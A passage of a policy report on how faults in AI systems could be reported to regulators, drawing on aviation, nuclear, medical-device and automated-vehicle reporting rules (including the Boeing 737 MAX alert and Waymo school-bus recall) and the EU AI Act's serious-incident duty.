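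Official guidance on incidents without an attacker is still at an early stage. At NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed two separate lines of work, one to update existing cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The ambulance fault was a malfunction, so it belongs in the second. NIST has since published the participants' views and the workshop's main findings as an internal report, IR 8621.

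The report covers gaps in preparedness and response. The bulletin announcing it, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists future work, including an update of SP 800-61, possible new resources for model developers, and further work on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. NIST also wants to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide their responsibilities. For now, the ambulance centre and its provider would have to divide theirs by contract, including who warns the other centres on a Saturday night and how soon.

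## How do aviation and nuclear power make companies report faults?

Federal rules require American aircraft makers and nuclear suppliers to report serious faults to a regulator, whatever their contracts say, and in some cases before the fault has hurt anyone. Both industries also have other reporting channels. An aircraft maker may know about a software error that no pilot has noticed, a pilot may know about a confusing instruction that the manufacturer hasn't heard of, and either may not want to talk about it.

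### The aircraft maker's 24 hours

Section 21.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 21.3) requires manufacturers to report certain faults. It applies to companies with approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for an aircraft design or for making certain parts. According to the text used in training by ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, these companies must report any failure, malfunction or defect in their products that they determine has led to any of 13 listed occurrences. These include engine failures, fires caused by faulty equipment, and the loss of more than one airspeed, altitude or attitude instrument.

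A company must also report a defect that has not yet caused a listed occurrence if it determines that the defect could lead to one and the defective product has left the factory's quality system. The blind spot in the ambulance software would be this kind of defect.

The company must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable fault exists, according to ARSA's materials. The rule sets no limit on how long the company may take to decide. It exempts faults that the company attributes to improper maintenance or use, and those that someone else has already reported, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

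Airlines have their own duty to report mechanical faults to the FAA. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires them to submit each day's occurrences within the next 96 hours. The FAA can therefore learn of a fault even if the manufacturer thinks it unimportant. But airlines can report only what is noticed by their crews and mechanics, who are unlikely to notice when a warning fails to appear.

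### The alert that did not work

Boeing's 737 MAX has two vanes on its nose that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds, the pilots' displays should show the message "AOA Disagree". Boeing meant every MAX to have this alert. But the display software made it work only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack indicator, which airlines had to buy as an option, according to a Boeing statement in Arabian Aerospace's *Boeing releases statement on 737 MAX disagree alert*. Congressional investigators later said that more than 80% of the aircraft were affected.

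Boeing's engineers found the error within several months of the first deliveries in May 2017, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Held Off for Months on Disclosing Faulty Alert on 737 Max* (2019). Its experts concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety or operation, and a review board deferred the fix to the next planned update of the display software. According to HMG Aerospace, Boeing said its senior leaders were not involved in the review and first heard of the issue after a crash.

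In that crash, on 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX went into the sea off Indonesia with 189 people on board. One of its vanes was reading about 21 degrees too high, which activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. In early November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin and the FAA issued a directive. Both described the alert as available only on aircraft with the optional indicator, as though Boeing had designed it that way. Boeing told the FAA what its engineers had found in 2017 only after the bulletin and directive were out, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019).

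A second Boeing review in December again found no safety issue. Aviation Today (2019) reported that the FAA also rated the fault "low risk" but said that earlier communication with the airlines would have helped to avoid confusion. In March 2019, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346. Boeing explained the fault publicly that May.

Boeing may not have broken the 24-hour rule. A missing message is not on the list of reportable occurrences, and the 24 hours do not start if the company has decided that the defect is harmless. Boeing told the FAA that it had followed its "standard process", according to ASDNews (2019). But the people judging the fault worked for Boeing, which would have to pay for an urgent repair, and nobody outside the company had to see their reasoning.

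They may also have considered the alert too narrowly. On its own it looks dispensable, because pilots do not need the angle of attack to fly a 737. But on the MAX, MCAS acted on the reading from a single vane, which made a disagreement between the vanes much more important. An ambulance software provider could make the same mistake by judging a transcription error to be cosmetic without checking how the ranking model uses the transcript.

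### Investigators with no stake in the answer

Indonesian investigators disagreed with Boeing, and their final report of October 2019 listed the missing alert among nine contributing factors. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, which landed safely. Because no alert appeared, that crew could not record one in the maintenance log, which would have helped mechanics find the bad vane before the next morning. The alert still might not have saved the flight. The mechanics could have misread the log, and the pilots on the last flight would still have had to deal with MCAS.

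The investigation followed Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the accident standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered may take part, with advisers from the manufacturer. The investigating body must be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator approved the aircraft and may have contributed to the accident. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. It does not assign blame or liability, which courts can do separately.

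This channel is thorough, but it is slow and usually begins after people have died. Under Annex 13, investigators should issue a final report within 12 months if possible. French investigators took three years to investigate Air France 447, partly because the flight recorders lay on the ocean floor for almost two years. Investigators depend on flight recorders, just as anyone investigating the ambulance centre would depend on its logs.

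### How NASA removes the names

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what a controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the FAA set up a confidential reporting programme after the crash investigation showed how little information the parties shared.

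The programme began in April 1975, and within four months the FAA had handed the reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish pilots. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or anyone else can report an actual or potential safety problem. Each form has a strip with the reporter's identifying details, and NASA handles it as follows:

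1. Staff screen the report. If it describes a crime, they send it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names still on it. If it describes an accident, they send it to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and to the FAA, also with names.
2. For every other report, they can use the strip to contact the reporter if something is unclear.
3. They stamp the strip with the time and return it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
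4. They delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. If the danger is urgent, they then alert the FAA and others who need to know.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for identities and may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality. But once the identification strip is removed from a report, nobody can ask the reporter further questions. Researchers also cannot use the number of reports to measure how often something happens, because people choose what to report.

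Anonymity does not help a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers in another way, such as from radar data. For that case the FAA offers a limited waiver. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
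- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip provides that proof. A pilot can file any number of reports, but because the finding still counts, they can effectively use the waiver only once in five years. The waiver therefore gives people a reason to report honest mistakes without protecting someone who keeps making them.

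The FAA's promise does not bind employers, so an airline could still discipline the pilot if it learned of the mistake. The promise would also mean little to an ambulance call-taker, who has no federal licence to lose and mostly fears a manager. Proposals for similar protection in AI would have to address workers' fear of their managers. NASA has promoted the model outside aviation, including in slides for a cybersecurity audience that have a section on applying it to other fields (NASA, 2021).

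### Nuclear suppliers and the "substantial safety hazard"

The nuclear counterpart to the aircraft maker's duty is Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 21), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first issued in 1977. It covers defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a loss of safety function that causes "a major reduction in the degree of protection" for the public. It applies even if nobody has been hurt and the defective part has not failed. eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* puts the duty personally on directors and senior officers of companies that build, own, operate or supply nuclear facilities.

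Suppliers matter because one factory may sell the same part to many plants. At a power plant, Part 21 applies to "basic components", which help to contain the reactor's coolant, shut the reactor down and keep it safe, or limit the consequences of an accident. It also covers related design, testing and consulting work, so a firm that supplied only a calculation might have to report an error in it. Every purchase contract for a basic component must state that Part 21 applies.

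An ordinary catalogue part is exempt from defect reporting until someone tests it and formally accepts it for safety use, a process called dedication. Whoever dedicates the part is then responsible for evaluating and reporting its defects. The same rule could apply to AI providers that build on another company's model. The ambulance software provider would have to evaluate and report the model's faults once it accepted the model for ranking emergency calls, even if the model's developer had never intended that use.

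Part 21 also limits how long a company can think about a defect. Suppose the maker of a relay that helps to shut down reactors finds that one batch has the wrong spring. If it uses all the time available, the sequence runs like this:

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company finishes documenting that the relay departs from its specification. The rule calls this "discovery". |
| 60 | It finishes evaluating whether the departure could create a substantial safety hazard, or sends the NRC an interim report with a completion date. |
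| About 67 | A director or responsible officer learns of the defect, within five working days of the evaluation. |
| About 69 | The company notifies the NRC by telephone or by fax, which the rule still prefers. |
| About 97 | It sends a written report with the number and location of the affected relays, the planned correction and any advice to customers. |

These deadlines are outer limits, because the company must evaluate the defect as soon as practicable. Ten weeks is still a long time for a dangerous part to stay in service without the regulator knowing, and a company could delay "discovery" by being slow with the paperwork. If a supplier cannot judge the hazard itself, it has five working days to tell its customers, who then evaluate it. This rule would suit the provider of the ambulance software, which might know that an update had changed some rankings but not whether the change could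 kill anyone.

Under a rule like Part 21, Boeing would have had about two months to evaluate the missing alert. It might well have decided that the fault was harmless and reported nothing. But companies under Part 21 must keep their evaluations for at least five years, including those that found no reportable defect, and let the NRC inspect these records. An inspector could then have read Boeing's reasoning before the first crash. A director who knowingly fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes.

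In July 2026 the NRC proposed an alternative set of quality-assurance rules that would remove its oversight of suppliers "when appropriate" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). In September it also proposed to "clarify and update" defect reporting (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

### A call within hours, a report within weeks

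Plant operators report events under two further rules, and doing so also satisfies their own duty under Part 21. Section 50.72 requires quick notice, even for events that are not emergencies. Operators have one, four or eight hours to report these, depending on the type of event, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). For example, they have four hours to report an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor, and eight hours to report a condition that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job, even if the plant didn't need the system at the time.

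Section 50.73 then requires the operator to file a written Licensee Event Report giving the cause, the consequences for safety, the corrections and any similar earlier events. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, noted in a letter to the regulator that operators have 60 days to file it.

Splitting the report in two lets the operator avoid choosing between speed and accuracy. The person who telephones after three hours may not know why a pump stopped, and the plant can retract the notice if the event turns out not to qualify. The NRC publishes the notices, and its *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025) list a batch for every working day from 2 to 26 September. The ambulance centre could also report in two steps, giving the phrase and the software version on Saturday night and sending an explanation once the provider has one.

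In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, petitioned to end the quick notices for events that are not emergencies. It argued that they duplicate other communication with the NRC, which stations its own inspectors at each plant. According to an NRC notice, 11 of the 16 public comments supported the petition, all from the institute and reactor operators. NRC staff worried that the public would lose information and that inspectors would have to manage voluntary reports. According to Sieracki's *50.72 Proposed Rule*, the commissioners told the staff in 2021 to revise the rule without moving the work of gathering and checking the facts from operators to inspectors.

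The staff then recommended removing six of the notice requirements and keeping most of the rest, according to a later NRC document. The September 2026 proposal revisits these notices, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. Removing some notices could be sensible if nobody acts on them. But anyone copying the system might wrongly conclude that the written report is enough, when it can arrive two months after other plants needed the warning.

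### What AI deployment lacks

These channels work partly because the industries are small. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, so NRC staff can read every notice and phone the plant. The country has more than 5,000 emergency call centres, and they are only one possible use of AI. Finding people who could judge reports from ambulance centres, banks and waterworks alike would probably be harder than handling the number of reports. If 5,000 centres each sent one report a month and each report took half an hour to read, 17 full-time staff could read them all. Far fewer companies develop the large models that many AI products rely on, so a reporting duty on those suppliers, like Part 21's, would be easier to supervise than one on every deployer.

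Aviation and nuclear power also have approved designs, which make faults easier to recognise. The Part 21 process starts with a departure from a written specification. Boeing's engineers could tell that the alert was faulty because the requirements called for it on every aircraft. A contract for call-ranking software might require only that it rank 95% of test calls correctly, and the Friday update could meet that target despite its blind spot. The centre could partly fix this by adding to the contract a set of calls that the software must never place in the lower classes, so that a single failure would count as a defect. Unlike an aircraft's approved design, a rented AI model can also change overnight without the customer's knowledge.

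The third advantage is a regulator with enough expertise to question a company's account and enough power to make the company act. The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval to sell its next design, whereas most AI providers in the United States can sell a product without a licence. Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgement. The FAA agreed with Boeing that the missing alert was a low risk, though it had the information to assess that risk only after the first crash. An AI regulator that received the ambulance report on Saturday night would also need someone on duty who understood it, and the authority to make the provider warn every other centre.

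## How are faults reported in medical devices and automated cars?

American companies already have to report certain failures of AI medical devices and automated driving systems. Regulators publish much of what they receive, so outsiders can check how useful the reports are. There are few reports on AI devices, and many lack basic details. Crash reports are more numerous, but Waymo did not have to file any when its cars began driving past stopped school buses, because the cars had not hit anything.

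### What device makers and hospitals must report

In the US, Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 803) governs fault reporting for medical devices, from hip implants to diagnostic software. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause such harm, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* The manufacturer has 30 calendar days from learning of the event. The information can come from any source, according to FDA's *Attachment C*, so a phone call from a patient's husband can start the 30-day period. The limit falls to five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

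Hospitals have a narrower duty than manufacturers and need not report malfunctions. They have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer alone, according to *Medical device adverse event reporting FDA MDR guide*. If these rules covered the ambulance centre and its software, the software provider would have to report the near miss with the heart-attack patient, because a repeat of the fault could kill someone. But the provider might never hear of it, because the centre would have no duty to pass it on.

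The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, sets shorter reporting deadlines. Manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health. An incident that might have led to such harm also counts. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, which Part 803 does not require.

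### 943 reports on 823 devices

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's database for reports on 823 AI devices that the agency had cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, an average of just over one per device, but these were very unevenly spread. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023 and found that only 5.2% had any reported adverse events. Manufacturers had recalled 5.8%, so some recalled devices had no reported adverse events.

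Two types of product accounted for 594 of the 943 reports (63%). A laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319, and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app had 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but in their table the four largest product types account for only 82%. Reporting was highly concentrated by either figure. These products were not necessarily the worst, since they may have had more users, or makers who took the reporting duty more seriously.

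The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. Many of the glucose monitor's reports described mistakes by users. For example, one man used an expired cartridge of test strips. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill a patient.

The FDA's categories are not very informative. Manufacturers classified 91% of the AI reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. They classified two as deaths, but neither report gave any reason to think the device was involved. In another case, a patient received a negative result from a heart analysis and later needed urgent treatment for chest pain. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake and the software had worked correctly.

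Many reports also lack the details an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. These gaps were larger than for other devices, and they matter more for AI because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients. The AI reports are also hard to find. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* had to search by manufacturer and product name, and the main code for software problems covers ordinary programs as well as AI.

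### Faults that look like ordinary errors

A more basic problem is that each report describes one event, but some AI faults show up only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is faulty, but no single case would show this.

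The same problem arises when a model performs worse on a new group of patients. Suppose a program misses 5% of strokes in most patients but 15% in a group that was rare in its training data. A hospital that treats 20 stroke patients from this group in a year would see three misses instead of one, and doctors could easily mistake each one for the kind of error they expect. Fifty such hospitals would see about 150 misses instead of 50, far too many to be chance. But to notice the excess, someone would need to know how many patients from the group the program had assessed, which the database doesn't record.

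Doctors may also stop using a tool that does not help them. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody would normally report this as a malfunction, so the regulator would not learn of it.

They propose that manufacturers update the FDA every quarter if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device. The updates could include checks of how well the model works for different groups. A label like the nutrition label on food could also show hospitals which patients the developer had tested the model on. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance moves in this direction by advising manufacturers to plan how they will monitor a device's performance after it goes on sale. Such monitoring would be more likely than individual reports to reveal the stroke program's fault, if someone thought to check the right group.

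### The crash-reporting order

The main reporting rule for automated cars is Standing General Order 2021-01, first issued in June 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. It currently applies to 106 named companies and covers both automated driving systems (SAE Levels 3 to 5) and Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system switched off just before the impact.

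NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these deadlines:

| What happened in the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage probably exceeded $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
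| Damage was smaller, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, even if the notice is a news story it has not verified. A company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

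The 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. Companies had objected that the one-day deadline required staff to be available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* acknowledged that the agency often did not follow up for several days, and that most companies contacted it directly about particularly noteworthy crashes. That is a reasonable case for five days, but only because NHTSA was often not acting on the reports sooner. Five days would be far too slow for the ambulance fault, where other centres need a warning the same night.

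NHTSA planned to propose a rule in November 2025 that would make the order permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, it decided to keep the order in its current form for now. The order's three-year term runs until April 2028. The agency expects reports of about 5,425 automated-driving crashes and 3,704 Level 2 crashes a year.

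### Why raw counts cannot rank companies

These reports alone don't show which company's cars are safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to tell the agency how many cars they run or how far they drive. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes after driving 50 million miles, and another reports 20 after driving 2 million. The second reports fewer crashes, but it has ten per million miles, while the first has two.

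Dividing crash counts by miles driven would still not allow a fair comparison of safety, because a taxi in a crowded city centre meets more hazards per mile than a lorry on an empty motorway. The counts also include crashes that the automated car did not cause, such as when another driver hits it from behind at a red light.

A company may not know how many crashes its cars with Level 2 systems have had. Some manufacturers receive data from the car almost immediately after a crash. Others have to wait for the owner to contact them, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer could therefore report fewer crashes simply because it collects less data.

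The reports are still useful for finding problems. If three cars with the same software hit the same kind of barrier, an investigator can look for a common cause without mileage data. NHTSA designed the order for this purpose. Its older "early warning" reports were too slow because companies file them quarterly, and those reports do not identify which vehicles have automated driving.

### The separate duty to report a defect

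US law also requires vehicle manufacturers to report safety defects to NHTSA and provide a remedy, whether or not there has been a crash. The report is generally due within five working days. As with the aircraft maker's duty, that period starts when the company itself determines that there is a defect. NHTSA can also investigate without waiting for a report, and it can order a recall.

A company can recall cars for a software fault without bringing them in. It sends them a new version of the software and files a report describing the defect and the remedy. For many recalls, it must also send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones on how many vehicles have been repaired. Ansley, the head of the agency's recall division, reminded Waymo of this requirement after a different recall in 2026.

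A company can report a crash quickly because it can describe what happened without knowing the cause. A defect report takes more judgement because someone has to decide that the product is faulty and that the fault is dangerous, but it can reach the regulator before anyone is hurt.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers generally have to stop and wait, because a child may cross the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early.

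Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. When a car was correctly waiting for a school bus, the software could now treat it as being in the bus's way and make it drive on to clear the path. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed.

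Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station aired video of a Waymo car going around a bus that month.

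On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's cars. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists one incident reported by the media and none reported by the manufacturer. The agency reasoned that there had probably been other incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. It reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

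Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. The company said its fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

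The recall report is dated 10 December and covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The report came 79 days after the first known case and more than three weeks after every car had received the fix.

NHTSA could not have learned of the school bus incidents any sooner through its crash-reporting order, because the order defines a crash as a physical impact. For the same reason, the order did not cover the Waymo cars that stopped at dead traffic lights during San Francisco's power cut, unless they were involved in a collision. When NHTSA demanded information about the school bus incidents on 3 December, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked separately for video of incidents that were not reportable under the order.

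Seven weeks later, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its crash report five days later, on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA heard about this one collision within hours, before anyone had established its cause, but waited 11 weeks for a defect report on a fault that affected the whole fleet.

### Did the fix work?

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin district counted five violations in November and another on 1 December. Some of the cars in the November cases may not yet have had the update, but Waymo had finished installing it before the December case.

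The clearest account of a later failure is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), whose findings are preliminary. In Austin on 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

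In that case, the update may have worked as Waymo intended, since the car stopped and waited, but the person who was supposed to resolve its uncertainty gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's recall report described only a software fault and a software remedy, so fixing that fault would not necessarily have prevented this failure.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and it could seek a wider recall.

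This is strong evidence that the remedy did not solve the whole problem, but it may still have helped. The faulty release was in general use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 over the next eight months of school, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to fewer than four. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

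Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

The best measure would be how many times Waymo's cars pass a stopped school bus per 1,000 they encounter. NHTSA may be able to calculate this, because in December 2025 it asked the company how many stopped school buses each car had encountered. The same measure would allow a fair comparison with human drivers. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and Waymo's cars may well do better than people overall. That would be a reason to keep them on the road in the meantime, but Waymo would still have to fix the defect, because one bad release can give thousands of cars the same fault.

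Every car already had the new software when Waymo filed its recall, so the company stated that no further recall schedule was necessary. A more useful rule would also require a company to report how often the dangerous behaviour occurred before and after the fix. In the school bus case, those figures would have to include mistakes by remote assistants, since those mistakes endanger a child crossing the road as much as the software's do.

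## What must be reported under AI laws, by whom and how fast?

If the ambulance centre were in the EU and the man with the heart attack had died, the software's provider would probably not yet have to report his death under the EU AI Act. The Act has a reporting duty for high-risk systems, but legislators have postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A separate duty is already in force for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products.

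People often confuse the two duties. The first applies to products based on their use, even if the software is simple, while the second applies to models based on their capability, whatever they are used for. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois impose the second kind of duty.

### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

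- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on the duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, that September, but it is still missing some examples. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

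Under the draft, serious harm to health includes a condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer. If the wrong ranking delayed the man's ambulance and he spent two extra days in hospital, that would count.

The draft defines the other categories narrowly. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt or records are permanently lost. A 12-hour blackout that ends when engineers restart the grid would probably not have to be reported, unless it also killed or seriously injured someone. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they are significant and large-scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity.

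### How certain must the provider be about the cause?

A provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The link can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, so a doctor misses a condition they would otherwise have found easily. The ambulance provider therefore could not avoid reporting just because a call-taker had accepted the software's class. However, the draft excludes harm caused by unexpected user errors, and a provider might argue that an experienced call-taker should have noticed the mistake.

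The draft also describes the causal test as whether it is "more probable" than not that the harm would have been avoided, which could exclude a lot of real harm. Suppose the fault delays ambulances for 100 heart-attack patients. Ten would have had lasting heart damage anyway, and the delay causes it in five more. Each of the 15 damaged patients then has a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the delay. A provider that applied the draft's wording to each patient separately would report none of these cases, although the software had injured five people. A regulator could read the Act's own phrase, "reasonable likelihood", as calling for a report at a one-in-three chance.

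### Two, ten or fifteen days

The provider must report immediately once it has made the causal link. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member countries.
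- **10 days** for a death.
- **15 days** for any other serious incident.

A provider that does not yet know enough for a full report can send an incomplete one and add the rest later, much as nuclear plant operators do. Providers report to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for product rules) in the country where the incident happened. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission.

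Under the draft guidance, the reporting period starts only on the day the provider itself becomes aware of the incident. Under the Act's wording, if the centre linked a death to the ranking on Sunday and the provider heard about it on Friday, the provider could have five days left to report it instead of ten. A provider would be wise to plan for the shorter period and to require prompt notice in its contracts.

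### Keeping the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The draft's examples include software updates, changes to settings, overwritten training data and modified logs.

The provider can still restore the old version of the ranking on Saturday night if it informs the authorities first, which it can do in a short initial report. It should also save a complete copy of the faulty version before replacing it. The centre can switch the ranking off at once, because that leaves the software unchanged.

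The rule is harder to follow if the provider rents its model. The company that runs the model could update or retire it the next day, and Article 73 does not oblige that company to preserve the old version. The provider would need a contract that requires the company to preserve it.

### What did the 2026 amendment postpone?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements for those systems, and most duties of their providers and deployers (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3). These provisions will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

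The most sensible reading of Article 73 is that its reporting duty has no practical effect until December 2027. The article is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change its start date of 2 August 2026, so read alone, it is already in force. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. Until they do, it is unclear how a provider could know that its system was high-risk.

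Systems put on the market before the new dates have even longer, because the Act's high-risk rules generally apply to them only once their design changes significantly. The same goes for later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a public ambulance centre's software could remain outside the duty until then, while a private ambulance company's could remain outside it indefinitely. The Friday update might end the exemption because it changed how the software ranked most calls, but the regulation does not define a "significant" change.

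An attack on the software could be reportable sooner. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. This duty would not cover the faulty update, because no attacker was involved.

### When another law takes over

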